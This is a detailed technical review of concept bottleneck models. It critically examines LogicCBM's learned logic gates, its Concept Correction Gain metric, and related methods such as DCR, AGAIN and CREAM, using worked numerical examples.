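Nobody knows the correct logical rule for a grasshopper sparrow, so Vemuri and colleagues also tested whether LogicCBM can recover rules they had set themselves. They compared it with Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), a model designed to produce a separate rule for each image, from *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023).

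DCR represents each concept both as a score and as a vector with more detail about the image. For each class, one small network uses the vectors to select the relevant concepts, and another determines whether each should be present or absent. DCR joins these conditions with AND to form a rule. In Barbiero and colleagues' example, the rule for a banana is "not round AND yellow", and softness is irrelevant because bananas can be soft or hard. DCR then evaluates the rule on the concept scores alone. To describe a whole class, it joins the rules from all the training images with OR.

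On the XOR dataset, DCR's combined rule was "(a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b)", while LogicCBM learned "a XOR b". Both rules are correct and equivalent, but LogicCBM's is shorter and used 16 parameters instead of 180. With three inputs, where the class is true if an odd number of inputs are true, DCR needs a chain of ANDs for each true case, while LogicCBM stacks two XORs. Vemuri and colleagues trained their models for both tasks directly on the truth tables, which have four and eight rows. The tests show that a unit can pick the right gate when it has the right inputs, but not whether LogicCBM can find those inputs among hundreds of concepts.

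The third test, CLEVR-Logic, uses computer-generated pictures of simple objects. The concepts are shapes (sphere, cone, cube and cylinder), and each class is a logical rule about them. One class, for example, contains pictures with a sphere or a cone but not both. About 20 pictures per class were enough for training. LogicCBM recovered the three rules that Vemuri and colleagues list and made no errors on them, while DCR's error rates were 0.4%, 0.5% and 1.7%. Each model had only two training runs, and DCR's 1.7% varied by 1.5 percentage points.

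The version of LogicCBM used on CLEVR-Logic was much closer in structure to the rules it had to find than the version used on photographs. It had two layers of 15 units, and its predicates were themselves the classes, with no weighted sum afterwards. Four shapes form only six pairs, so 15 random pairs are likely to include the right one. On CUB, each class is a weighted sum of 250 predicates over randomly paired concepts, so success on CLEVR-Logic is weak evidence that those predicates are true of the birds.

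The comparison with DCR covers only these small problems. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) tested DCR and a related rule-based model on larger ones. Both did well with few concepts, but their error approached 100% on CUB and CIFAR-10, which have more than 100 concepts. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to the long chains of ANDs, where one wrong concept makes the whole rule false. If a rule used 112 concepts and each was independently right 95% of the time, all would be right for only 0.3% of images. LogicCBM avoids the problem because each gate has two inputs and a wrong predicate only shifts a sum.

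### Can a person read the gates?

Vemuri and colleagues argue that logic gates add modelling capacity without making the model less interpretable. They support this with examples of learned predicates. One predicate for the grasshopper sparrow is that its primary colour is grey or its belly is olive, but not both. Another, for the ringed kingfisher, is that spotted wings imply black upperparts. They did not test whether people understand these predicates.

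In logic, an implication is true whenever its first part is false, so every bird without spotted wings satisfies the kingfisher predicate, including robins and swans. The SUN model's predicate for conference rooms has the same problem. It is true if a scene has both glass and an audience or has neither, so a forest, which has neither, fully satisfies it. Such a predicate can help to rule out some classes, but a person who reads it as a description of the class will misunderstand it.

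A gate's name can also be misleading, because LogicCBM keeps all 16 gates and takes the largest weighted result for each image. The unit from the earlier example, with weights of 0.6 for XOR and 0.3 for OR, behaves as follows for exact inputs.

| Inputs | 0.6 × XOR | 0.3 × OR | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept present | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both present | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Neither present | 0 | 0 | nearly 0 |

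For a picture with both concepts, the output comes from OR and is halfway between the other two cases. A person who reads this unit as XOR would instead expect the same output for "both" and "neither". This would hardly matter if nearly all the weight were on one gate, as in the networks of Petersen and colleagues, but Vemuri and colleagues do not report how concentrated the weights are. To describe the gates for a class, they run the model on all the class's images and average which gate gave the largest result, so their summary allows for the gate to vary from image to image.

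They also call each class's weighted sum of predicates a logic formula, but the sum is a numerical total, as in a standard model, and is never true or false. On CUB it has 250 terms per species instead of 312, but each term is harder to understand than a standard model's, which a person can check by looking at the bird.

### What the scores behind the gates mean

Even a clear gate such as "white fur XOR brown fur" is misleading if the "white fur" score does not track white fur. Vemuri and colleagues don't report concept accuracy, the share of scores that agree with the true values, for any dataset. Some of their other results give some evidence about whether the scores track their concepts.

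One is how the model reacts to the concept-loss weight α. Class accuracy fell steeply as Vemuri and colleagues raised it.

| Weight on the concept loss (α) | CUB | AwA2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reported (0.01 for CUB, 0.001 for the others) | 81.55% | 90.05% | 68.95% |
| 0.1 | 47.16% | 87.64% | 60.39% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 61.47% | 31.48% |

Leakage would explain this pattern, because a higher α leaves less room for it. The other possible explanation is that a large concept loss dominates the gradients during optimisation, so the class predictor learns too little in the available training time.

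In a separate experiment, Vemuri and colleagues trained the logic layer and class predictor directly on CUB's true concept values, without images, to compare LogicCBM with a ψ network from *Logic Explained Networks* (2021). A ψ network is a small neural network with so few connections that a logical formula can describe each neuron. LogicCBM reached 64% and the ψ network 51%, which is consistent with the warning in *Logic Explained Networks* that heavy pruning makes ψ networks inaccurate.

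In LogicCBM's own results, the same kind of class predictor reached 81% with scores predicted from photographs, compared with 64% with the true concept values. If the scores conveyed only the labelled concepts, replacing them with the true values should not lower accuracy by 17 points. Leakage is the obvious explanation, although CUB's labels for individual photographs contain many mistakes, and a detector trained on thousands of labels may average some of these mistakes out. The 47% accuracy at α = 0.1 is well below the 64% reached with true values. Removing leaked information would not by itself push accuracy below 64%, so the detector must still have made many errors or the training must have gone badly. Both explanations probably contribute. Reporting concept accuracy at each value of α would show how much the scores improved.

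Vemuri and colleagues report "concept alignment", the average cosine similarity between the concept scores of different images from the same class. Despite its name, it measures how alike those scores are, not whether they match the true concepts. LogicCBM scored higher than the standard model on CUB (0.93 against 0.86), and slightly higher on AwA2 and CIFAR-100, where both models scored above 0.97.

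Concepts can have high alignment without meaning anything. A detector that gave each species an arbitrary but fixed code would score a perfect 1, while a faithful detector could score much lower. In the arctic fox example that motivated the logic layer, a white fox has the values 1 and 0 for white and brown fur, and a brown fox has 0 and 1. The cosine similarity between the two is 0, the lowest possible for scores that are never negative, so the measure would penalise a detector for being right. Leakage of species information would tend to raise the score.

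A logic layer can also adapt to wrong concepts. If the detector learned to give a high score to fur that is *not* white, a unit could switch from "a AND b" to "NOT a AND b" and the predicted class would stay the same. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) studies more serious cases, called joint reasoning shortcuts, in which the concepts, the learned rules or both are wrong but the training labels still come out right. In one example, a model predicts whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training pairs never have an even digit followed by an odd one, so the model can get every training label right by recording only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0) and subtracting the second value from the first. For an even digit followed by an odd one, this gives −1, which is not a valid answer.

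*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) cites work showing these joint shortcuts for models without concept labels. LogicCBM uses concept labels, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. But with α = 0.01 the labels have a weak influence, and class accuracy alone would not reveal a shortcut.

### Correcting predicates instead of concepts

Correction could reveal a reversed concept score. If the "white fur" score were reversed, setting it to 1 for a white fox would make the prediction worse. Besides Concept Correction Gain, which the next section covers, Vemuri and colleagues ran a simpler correction experiment on the CUB photographs that each model had misclassified. In the other models, they replaced 4, 8 or 10 randomly chosen concepts with their true values. In LogicCBM, they replaced 2, 4 or 5 predicates, because each predicate contains two concepts. They then measured the share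 of these photographs that each model classified correctly. LogicCBM had the highest share, which they take as evidence that it has learned better relationships between concepts and classes.

It is better to correct both concepts of a pair together, because correcting only one can move an XOR further from its true value. In a weighted sum, moving a concept score towards its true value always moves that concept's contribution towards its true value too. In an XOR, the effect depends on the other input. Suppose an animal is both white and brown, but the scores are 0.4 for "white fur" and 0.3 for "brown fur". The XOR should be 0 but is 0.46. Correcting only "white fur" to 1 raises it to 0.7, and correcting "brown fur" to 1 as well lowers it to 0.

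But in LogicCBM, the experiment corrected predicates rather than concepts. It computed the gate's result from the two true concept values and replaced the predicate's output with that result. On average, each CUB concept appears in 1.6 of the 250 pairs, so many concepts feed more than one gate. If someone corrects a wrong wing colour in one predicate, any others that depend on it still use the wrong score, whereas correcting a concept in the standard model corrects it everywhere. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a person corrected a bird's wing colour and LogicCBM recomputed all its predicates.

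A correction could also have an exaggerated effect if the entered value leaves out the gate's weight. An XOR gate with a weight of 0.6 normally contributes at most 0.6. If the correction enters the gate's unweighted result of 1, the class predictor receives a larger value than this gate ever gave it in training. *LogicCBMs* does not specify whether the entered value includes the weight.

The test also used different photographs for each model, since the models make different errors. LogicCBM misclassifies about 19% of the images and the standard model about 25%. LogicCBM's errors may be closer calls that a small change can reverse, or they may be harder cases. A fairer comparison would correct the same concepts for both models, on photographs that both get wrong.

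Evidence from other models does not suggest that logic in general makes corrections more effective. De Santis and colleagues compared class predictors, not including LogicCBM, by replacing a growing share of concepts with their true values on slightly noisy images. Among the models whose full set of formulas a person can inspect, the one that responded most to these corrections in classification had no logic gates. It learned a few linear formulas, and a separate network chose among them for each image. De Santis and colleagues think it did well because the true relationship between concepts and classes in these datasets is close to a mixture of linear functions. However, the network that chooses the formula works directly from the image, and nobody can inspect how it chooses or correct its choice through the concepts.

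## Concept Correction Gain: correcting the most misleading concept

A randomly chosen correction often has little to do with a model's mistake. Vemuri and colleagues therefore also tested correcting only the concept or predicate that seemed most responsible for the mistake. Concept Correction Gain (CCG) is the average rise in the model's confidence in the true class after this correction. They call it a worst-case measure and propose it for high-risk uses, where a single wrong decision can have serious consequences.

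### How the measure works

The procedure starts with an image that the model has misclassified. For each concept i, or each predicate in LogicCBM, it compares the weight for the true class y with the weight for the predicted class ŷ. It selects the one with the largest difference:

most misleading = the i with the largest |W(y, i) − W(ŷ, i)|

It then sets this concept to its true value and runs the class predictor again. For a predicate, the true value is the gate's result for the true values of its two concepts. CCG is the average change in the probability of the true class over a set C of images:

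CCG = (1 / |C|) · Σ (p_after − p_before)

The main text of *LogicCBMs* swaps the labels "before" and "after", which would give a helpful correction a negative score. The order given here matches the algorithm in Vemuri and colleagues' supplement, which computes one probability before the correction and the other after it.

Suppose a model separates cats from dogs with two concepts and gives a photograph of a dog these invented scores.

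| Concept | Predicted score | Weight for cat | Weight for dog | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pointy ears | 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| long muzzle | 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The total is 2.7 for cat and 1.2 for dog, so the model predicts "cat" and gives dog a probability of 0.18. "Pointy ears" has the largest weight difference. If the dog has floppy ears, the true value is 0, and correcting the concept lowers the total for cat to 0 and raises the probability of dog to 0.77, a gain of 0.59.

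Suppose a second dog gets the same scores but does have pointy ears. The true value is 1, so the correction raises the total for cat from 2.7 to 3. The probability of dog drops to 0.14, and the prediction stays wrong.

The second dog resembles the case that Vemuri and colleagues use to motivate CCG. They note that some dogs have pointy ears, though pointy ears are more common in cats, and suggest turning the concept off when a model mistakes a dog for a cat. But if the dog's ears are pointy, their procedure turns the concept fully on. As with the raven standing on grass, setting the concept to its true value cannot correct the mistake, because the misleading concept is present.

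Vemuri and colleagues compare CCG to activation patching, a technique for finding which internal parts of a network affect its output. Activation patching typically involves running a network on two inputs, copying an internal value from one run into the other, and measuring how the output changes. CCG also changes only one internal value, but takes the new value from a label instead of another run. Because the label describes the image, CCG is more relevant to whether a concept represents what it is named after.

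### Which images belong in the average

Vemuri and colleagues define |C| as the number of samples that "get corrected" when the true value replaces the chosen concept or predicate. This could mean all the images that receive a correction, or only those whose predicted class becomes correct. The average for the two dogs is 0.27 under the first reading and 0.59 under the second.

On the second reading, CCG doesn't depend on how many errors the corrections fix, so a model in which correction fixes one error out of 1,000 could score as high as one in which it fixes 500. The supplement slightly supports this reading, since it describes the last step as checking whether the change corrects the model's prediction.

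Neither reading covers images that the model initially classified correctly. Their true and predicted classes are the same, so all the weight differences are zero and there is no most misleading concept to select. CCG therefore can't count correct predictions that a correction would make wrong.

### The reported scores

LogicCBM had by far the highest CCG on CUB. The sparse model in the table learns its concepts through contrastive learning, without concept labels.

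| Model | CCG on CUB |
|---|---|
| Small neural network (MLP) as class predictor | 0.117 |
| Standard model | 0.210 |
| Label-free model | 0.249 |
| Post-hoc model | 0.293 |
| Hard (Boolean) model | 0.308 |
| Sparse model | 0.358 |
| LogicCBM | 0.523 |

For the other datasets, Vemuri and colleagues compared only LogicCBM and the standard model.

| Model | AwA2 | CIFAR-100 | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
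| Standard model | 0.377 | 0.078 | 0.252 |
| LogicCBM | 0.485 | 0.410 | 0.616 |

The SUN result is the most interesting because the two models were equally accurate on that dataset, so CCG evidently depends on something that does not affect accuracy. However, the scores do not include any measure of how much they vary between training runs. The AwA2 and CIFAR-100 labels also describe whole classes, so correcting a concept on those datasets gives the model information about the class whether or not the concept is visible in the image.

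For the earlier experiment with random corrections, Vemuri and colleagues plot the share of misclassified birds that each model got right after correction. The plot's axis ends at 0.14, so LogicCBM still misclassified at least about 86% of these photographs even with five predicates corrected. CCG selects more influential predicates, so it should repair more errors, but an average rise of 0.52 over all misclassified birds would still be surprising after such a low success rate. This is another reason to suspect that the average includes only the repaired birds.

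The score for the MLP is hard to interpret because the selection rule requires a direct weight from each concept to each class, and a network with a hidden layer has no such weights.

The hard model had a higher Concept Correction Gain than the standard model even though its accuracy on CUB was almost 12 points lower. The hard model's concept scores are always 0 or 1, so correcting a wrong one changes it by 1. If a standard model wrongly scores "pointy ears" at 0.6, the same correction changes the score by only 0.6. A higher gain can therefore come from the format of the concept scores.

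### What else can raise or lower the score

The rule selects a concept by its weights, regardless of whether the concept's score is wrong. For the dog with pointy ears, it selects the ears, whose score of 0.9 is almost right. The muzzle would have been a better choice. If the dog has a long muzzle, changing the muzzle score from 0.6 to 1 raises the probability of dog from 0.18 to 0.33.

A better rule would take the error into account, as potential gain does, but would also consider the competing class:

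change in the true class's lead = (W(y, i) − W(ŷ, i)) · (true value − predicted score)

For this dog, the ears get −3 × 0.1 = −0.3 and the muzzle gets 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. CCG's rule also drops the sign of the weight difference, so it can select a concept that favours the true class and isn't misleading. It isn't a worst case in the usual sense, which would be the correction that helps least or does the most damage.

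A model can also get a higher CCG just by having larger weights overall, which make it more confident. Doubling all the weights in the example doesn't change any predicted class, before or after correction, because the class with the larger total still has the larger total. But correction now raises the probability of dog for the floppy-eared dog from 0.05 to 0.92, so the gain is 0.87 instead of 0.59.

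One of the published examples suggests that LogicCBM's weights are large. For a photograph of an Anna's hummingbird, correcting one predicate raised LogicCBM's confidence in the true species from 0.065 to 0.999 and lowered its confidence in the wrong species from 0.611 to 0.001. The standard model's confidence in the true species rose only from 0.306 to 0.418. With a softmax, LogicCBM's shift means that the difference between the two species' totals changed by about 9. If the predicate's value changed by at most 1, its weights for the two species must differ by about 9 or more.

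The effect would be even stronger if the corrected value omits the gate's weight, as it may also have done in the experiment with random corrections. The main text suggests that the corrected value is a plain 0 or 1, but the supplement uses the symbol for the weighted output. If the 16 gate weights were all equal, a predicate could never exceed 1/16 in training, and the class weights would have to be large for it to have any influence. Setting the predicate to 1 would then have up to 16 times its greatest normal effect.

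As in the experiment with random corrections, Vemuri and colleagues counted one predicate as two concepts, so they made two corrections in each of the other models. This equalises the number of labels but doesn't make the corrections equivalent. The algorithm in the supplement selects only one concept, and it is unclear how they chose the second.

Because the post-hoc and sparse models have no concept labels, Vemuri and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar the name of the selected concept is to the name of the true class. If the cosine similarity is above 0.5, the correction raises the concept's score to the highest that any concept has for that image. Otherwise, it lowers the score to the lowest. Whether the concept is treated as present therefore depends on the name of the true class and not on the image.

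Similarity between names is also a poor guide to what a class looks like. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.36 between "barbershop" and "a customer", measured with one such language model for a different purpose. A threshold of 0.5 would set "a customer" to the minimum even for a photograph of a barbershop full of customers. The scores of 0.293 and 0.358 for the post-hoc and sparse models are therefore not comparable with the rest of the table.

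### Separating gain from damage

An average can hide corrections that make predictions worse. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, therefore report improvements and damage separately. They measure each prediction by its loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the true class, in units called nats. "Useful gain" is the average of all decreases in loss, counting the other cases as zero, and "harm" is the corresponding average of all increases:

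loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain

In the example, the correction lowers the loss by 1.44 nats for the floppy-eared dog and raises it by 0.25 nats for the pointy-eared dog. Averaged over both dogs, the gain is 0.72 nats and the harm is 0.13. CCG combines the two effects if its average includes both dogs, but leaves out the harm if it includes only the repaired prediction.

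CCG is a difference, so its equation also includes the loss before correction. A model that goes from 0.18 to 0.77 has a higher gain than one that goes from 0.40 to 0.80, even though the second model is better both before and after the correction.

Lai and colleagues tested the separate measures on breast ultrasound images, where radiologists can correct features such as the shape or margin of a lump. They trained one model to minimise the average loss over possible corrections and another to minimise the worst-case loss. They gave both models the same starting predictions so that only their responses to correction differed. Training for the worst case made the model respond less to corrections of any kind. This lowered harm in all 21 combinations of training and test data, but it lowered useful gain even more. When they trained and tested on the public dataset BUS-BRA, harm fell by 0.039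 nats and useful gain by 0.073.

They also counted rescued cases, which the model got wrong before correction and right afterwards. Choosing models for low harm instead of low loss after correction reduced the share of rescued cases by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the class predictor. However, the models predicted the concepts poorly, and Lai and colleagues caution that better concept predictions could change the net effect.

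CCG can also err in the opposite direction, by giving a model a higher score because it responds more strongly to corrections. Lai and colleagues control for response size, which could help here. They multiply the effect of each correction by a constant, chosen so that two models cause equal harm on one set of images, and then compare the models' harm, useful gain and loss on other images. If the difference disappears, it came only from the strength of the response. A similar comparison between LogicCBM and the standard model would show how much of LogicCBM's lead in CCG comes from its large weights.

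Other measures also count the damage corrections do, because they cover all images from the start. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which introduces synthetic benchmarks for concept bottleneck models, defines the benefit of corrections as the improvement in expected performance. Park summarises a whole correction curve by the area under it. In Park's comparison on CIFAR-100, the energy-based model described earlier started at 37.6% accuracy but had an area of only 33.3. If the area is the average accuracy along the curve, corrections must have made this model worse at some point. Park's own model started at 40.0% and had an area of 51.0. A weakness of the area is that it mixes the starting accuracy with the response to correction.

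### Repaired and broken predictions

Shi and colleagues count how many errors a change to the concepts fixes and how many correct predictions it breaks. Their model converts both an image and the name of each possible class into concept scores, then picks the class whose scores best match the image's. Each match uses only the five concepts that contribute most.

Their main test raises the score of every concept labelled as present in the image. It differs from an ordinary correction because it adds a fixed amount to a score instead of replacing it, and it doesn't lower the scores of absent concepts. They tried three amounts, equal to 0.5, 1 and 2 times a typical high score (the 90th percentile of the positive ones). They also tried replacing all the scores with zeros and ones from the labels. The results for the 50,000 ImageNet test images were:

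| Change to the scores | Errors repaired | Correct predictions broken | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 81.7% |
| Small increase | 41.1% | 2.7% | 87.1% |
| Medium increase | 51.1% | 7.8% | 84.7% |
| Large increase | 52.8% | 17.3% | 77.3% |
| Replacement by 0 or 1 | 45.7% | 49.8% | 49.4% |

The large increase corrected the most errors, so it would look best in a test that, like CCG, covers only misclassified images. But it also made so many correct predictions wrong that accuracy fell below its original level. The small increase corrected fewer errors but gave the best overall result. On CUB, it corrected 60.7% of the errors and made 9.9% of the correct predictions wrong, which raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%.

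Replacing every score with its label came closest to a full correction and did the most damage. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which don't record how strong each concept is and miss many concepts. They argue, reasonably, that the result doesn't show the scores are meaningless, but it does mean that this model cannot safely accept plain yes-or-no answers about all its concepts.

### Controls with shuffled and wrong values

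Accuracy could also rise just because some scores were raised, regardless of which concepts they belong to. To check this, Shi and colleagues shuffled the labels between concepts, so that a label for "striped fur" might raise the score for "wheels". The shuffling preserved the number of positive labels per image and the overall distribution of concept frequencies. With shuffled labels, the small increase in scores left ImageNet accuracy at 81.1%, slightly below the original 81.7%. On CUB, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 53.5%. The benefit therefore depends on matching the labels to the right concepts.

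It may also depend on information about the true class. A language model listed concepts for each class, and an object detector searched each training image only for the concepts on its own class's list. If Shi and colleagues labelled the test images in the same way, every concept marked as present came from the true class's list. Raising the scores of those concepts would favour the true class even if the detector had found things that weren't there.

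Shuffling the labels between concepts doesn't rule out that the benefit comes from information about the class, because it destroys that information along with the information about the image. A stricter control would give each image the labels of another image from the same class. If accuracy rose just as much, the benefit would have come from the class and not from what was visible in the photograph.

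*REC-CBM* (2026) adds another kind of control. Its model grades written answers by first scoring them on each rubric item. The test replaces these scores with true, random, or deliberately wrong values. True values should improve the grades, and random or wrong values should make them worse. On one dataset, each rubric item had only three levels, so a random value sometimes matched the original or came close to it. The deliberately wrong value was always the most damaging level.

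The two dogs show why CCG would benefit from such a control. The false value for "pointy ears" is 1 for the floppy-eared dog and 0 for the other. Entering these values lowers the probability of dog to 0.14 for the first and raises it to 0.77 for the second. The average gain is 0.27, the same as with the true values. If only the repaired prediction counts, the gain is 0.59 with either the true or the false values. A positive CCG is therefore not enough to show that a model responds better to true values than to false ones.

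### Response curves in a hyperbolic model

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) cites LogicCBM but doesn't use CCG. Its model places concepts in a curved space where a general concept such as "animal" can contain specific ones such as "dog". Turning off a general concept also turns off the concepts inside it.

For each misclassified image, they gradually lowered the score of a selected concept and recorded the model's confidence in the wrong class. Unlike a single number, the resulting curve shows how large a change the model needs. They tested three choices of concept: the largest contributor to the wrong class, a large contributor that was actually absent from the image, and a random active concept.

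Confidence in the wrong class fell faster in the hyperbolic model than in a label-free model with the same number of active concepts. When the selected concept was truly absent, the hyperbolic model also switched to the right class for 19% more images. The second result matters because lowering confidence in one wrong class can raise confidence in another.

Lowering random concepts had almost no effect, so the model does not simply react to every change. This is still weak evidence about what the concepts mean, because in a linear class predictor, lowering the largest contributor to a class always reduces that class's total more than lowering a smaller one by the same proportion. The curves also had a similar shape whether or not Uyterlinde and colleagues checked that the concept was absent, which suggests that the curves mainly measure a concept's influence.

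This comparison has the same problem as the one between predicates and concepts, because one change in the hyperbolic model can turn off a whole group. Uyterlinde and colleagues tried to use WordNet, a database of relations between words, to give the label-free model a similar ability, and found no benefit. But none of that model's largest contributors had more specific concepts below them in WordNet, so there was nothing extra to turn off.

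### Measures without true concept values

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) proposes a set of measures for concept bottleneck models that doesn't include CCG. It criticises earlier evaluations for testing corrections in idealised settings, where every concept receives its true value. Its closest alternative to CCG ranks concepts by how much the true class's total is expected to change without them. One curve records how quickly performance falls as concepts are removed in that order, and a second starts with no concepts and records performance as they are added back. The curves show whether a prediction depends on a few concepts, but they can't show whether those concepts have the right names, because they don't use the concepts' true values.

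*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir et al., 2026) replaces the concept scores with text. One model writes captions for an image, with class names removed, and a second model predicts the class from the captions alone. The concepts are phrases extracted afterwards by deleting words from the captions and finding which deletions most lower the score for the true class.

To test corrections, they added the highest-ranked phrase for the true class to every caption in the 20 classes with the most errors in each dataset. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on a flower dataset, from 62.3% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100, and from 41.7% to 55.5% on CUB. These figures cover all the test images in the selected classes, so they account for any correct predictions that the extra phrase made wrong.

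However, the phrase partly reveals the true class, because Cagliyan and colleagues chose it to raise that class's score and didn't check whether it describes the photograph. If the highest-ranked phrase for a species is "red crown", a bird with its head hidden gets the same phrase. The rise in accuracy shows that the classifier responds to its most influential phrases, but not that it responds to accurate descriptions.

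They report no control with phrases from other classes or with random phrases. In a better test of correction, a person would add only details that are visible in the image but missing from the captions. The benefit of a single phrase was also limited on CUB, where the classifier got 44.5% of the photographs wrong even with a hint chosen for the right species.

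## Rules written in advance, and how wrong concepts can satisfy them

LogicCBM learns its gates from data, so it can learn a gate that an expert would reject. Other models start from rules supplied by people, such as "a dog has no wings". One approach compares the finished concept scores with the rules and repairs any contradictions. Another builds the rules into the network, so each class can depend only on concepts an expert has approved for it.

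### Finding and repairing contradictions

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Factor Graph-Based Interpretable Neural Networks*, take the first approach with AGAIN, a model designed to protect explanations against disturbed inputs. Earlier research had found that small, deliberate changes to an image can add or remove concepts from a model's explanation without changing the predicted class. In the paper's example, a model still predicts "dog", but its explanation lists wings and plumage. The usual defence is to retrain the model on disturbed images, which helps mainly against the kinds of disturbance used in training. AGAIN does not need to be trained on disturbed images because it checks the concept scores at test time.

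The rules state that two concepts, or a concept and a class, either go together or exclude each other. Each rule has a weight between 0 and 1 that expresses how much confidence it deserves. AGAIN stores the rules in a factor graph, a network that connects every rule to the concepts and classes it mentions. To check an image, it rounds each concept score to 0 or 1 and takes the predicted class as given. It then computes how probable this assignment of concepts is under the rules:

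P(concepts | class) = exp(Σ wᵢψᵢ) / Σ over all possible assignments of exp(Σ wᵢψᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of rule i, and ψᵢ is 1 if the assignment satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. AGAIN accepts the scores if their probability is more than 0.9 times that of the best possible assignment, and otherwise treats them as disturbed.

Suppose a perturbed photograph of a dog gets the scores fur = 1, wings = 1 and feathers = 0. The rules and weights below are invented.

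| Rule | Weight | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| A dog has fur | 0.9 | yes |
| A dog has no wings | 0.8 | no |
| Wings and feathers go together | 0.6 | no |

The satisfied rules have a total weight of 0.9. The best assignment, which has fur but neither wings nor feathers, satisfies all three rules, for a total weight of 2.3. The probabilities of the two assignments are 0.08 and 0.32, so the scores fail the test. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels out, so the scores pass only if their total weight is within −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 of the best total.

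AGAIN repairs the scores one broken rule at a time. It tries switching each concept in the rule, alone and in combination, and adds up the effect on that rule and on the others that share a concept with it. Switching off "wings" gains 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, while switching on "feathers" gains only 0.6. AGAIN therefore switches off "wings" and passes the repaired scores to the class predictor.

The example applies a class rule only when the model predicts that class. Li and colleagues write "go together" as "if and only if", which can't be meant literally for all classes at once, because "black wings if and only if crow" would imply that ravens don't have black wings.

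### What the repair achieves

Li and colleagues tested AGAIN on three datasets. Besides CUB, they used the hospital records of 17,289 patients, where 22 concepts describe vital signs and the class is a warning score from 0 to 15. The third dataset has 79,261 images, each made of four handwritten digits. The number of rules ranged from 46 for the digits to 15,063 for CUB.

Li and colleagues derived the CUB rules from bird experts' scores instead of writing them by hand. The experts had scored, from 0 to 100, how strongly each concept goes with each species. A score near 100 became a rule that the concept and species go together, and a score near 0 became a rule that they exclude each other. Two concepts got a joint rule if their scores across the species were strongly correlated. This produced 11,300 rules between species and concepts, covering about half of the 22,400 possible pairs.

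The table shows results on CUB for the strongest disturbance, of a type not used in training the retrained models. The rule score rises with the weight of the satisfied rules, up to a maximum of 100.

| Model | Rule score, undisturbed | Rule score, disturbed | Concepts correct, disturbed | Species correct, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, retrained | 93.4 | 39.7 | 80.4% | 59.6% |
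| Energy-based model, retrained | 93.6 | 66.7 | 80.7% | 59.6% |
| Standard model with rules between concepts | 96.5 | 85.0 | 83.5% | 59.4% |
| AGAIN | 96.3 | 92.1 | 93.9% | 59.6% |

On the hospital records, AGAIN's rule score under the same disturbance was 92.3, compared with 40.8 for the retrained standard model. The rule score is weak evidence, because the repair works by satisfying those same rules. Concept accuracy is a better test, and AGAIN led by more than 10 points on that measure on CUB. Part of that lead may come from copying the species' usual concepts, since AGAIN takes the predicted species as given and has rules for about half of each species' concepts. The rule score was 84.0 with only the species rules and 80.1 with only the rules between concepts.

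Repairing the concepts did not improve species accuracy. AGAIN got about 15 more concepts right per photograph than the retrained standard model, but both identified 59.6% of the birds. The disturbances were designed not to change the predicted class, so there was little lost accuracy to recover. Even so, the class predictors evidently reached much the same answers whether or not those 15 concepts were correct, which casts doubt on the concepts as an explanation of the answer.

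AGAIN also depends on the predicted class being right, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If the model classifies a pigeon as a dog, the repair deletes the concept of wings, even though the pigeon has them. On undisturbed CUB photographs, AGAIN predicted the wrong species 37.5% of the time, yet its check accepted 98.7% of the photographs, so it must have accepted nearly all of the misidentified birds. The check detects contradictions created by a disturbance, but it rarely catches an ordinary mistake, because the concepts are consistent enough with the wrong species to pass.

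### Fixing which concepts each class may use

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead builds prior knowledge into the network. Its model, CREAM, starts with a graph of permitted links, both among concepts and from concepts to classes. The network sets every other connection to zero and learns the strength of the permitted ones. The graph therefore determines which concepts can influence a class, but not how. A different kind of constraint fixes only whether a concept counts for or against a class. For mutually exclusive concepts, such as "clothes" and "goods", a softmax makes the scores add up to 1.

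One of their datasets is Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. In its graph, "clothes" leads to "tops", and "tops" leads to the classes T-shirt, pullover and shirt. Someone checking why the model predicted "T-shirt" has only one concept to look at, "tops", which is also true of pullovers and shirts, so the concepts can't separate the three classes. CREAM can make up for this with a side-channel, which passes one extra number per class from the image to the class predictor. During training, Kalampalikis and colleagues switch this channel off at random so that the model still uses the concepts.

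The experiments used Fashion-MNIST with 8 concepts and again with 11, after adding the season in which people wear each item. They also included classifying bird species on CUB and detecting smiles in photographs of celebrities. The table gives class accuracy, with concept accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Clothing, 8 concepts | Clothing, 11 concepts | CUB | Smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model given the true concepts | 60.0% | 100% | 100% | 84.5% |
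| Standard model | 91.2% (96.7%) | 92.0% (97.3%) | 73.8% (80.9%) | 79.3% (79.8%) |
| CREAM without side-channel | 57.1% (99.1%) | 92.3% (97.5%) | 71.1% (85.7%) | 80.7% (78.5%) |
| CREAM | 92.4% (99.1%) | 92.4% (98.1%) | 72.9% (86.8%) | 80.9% (79.9%) |

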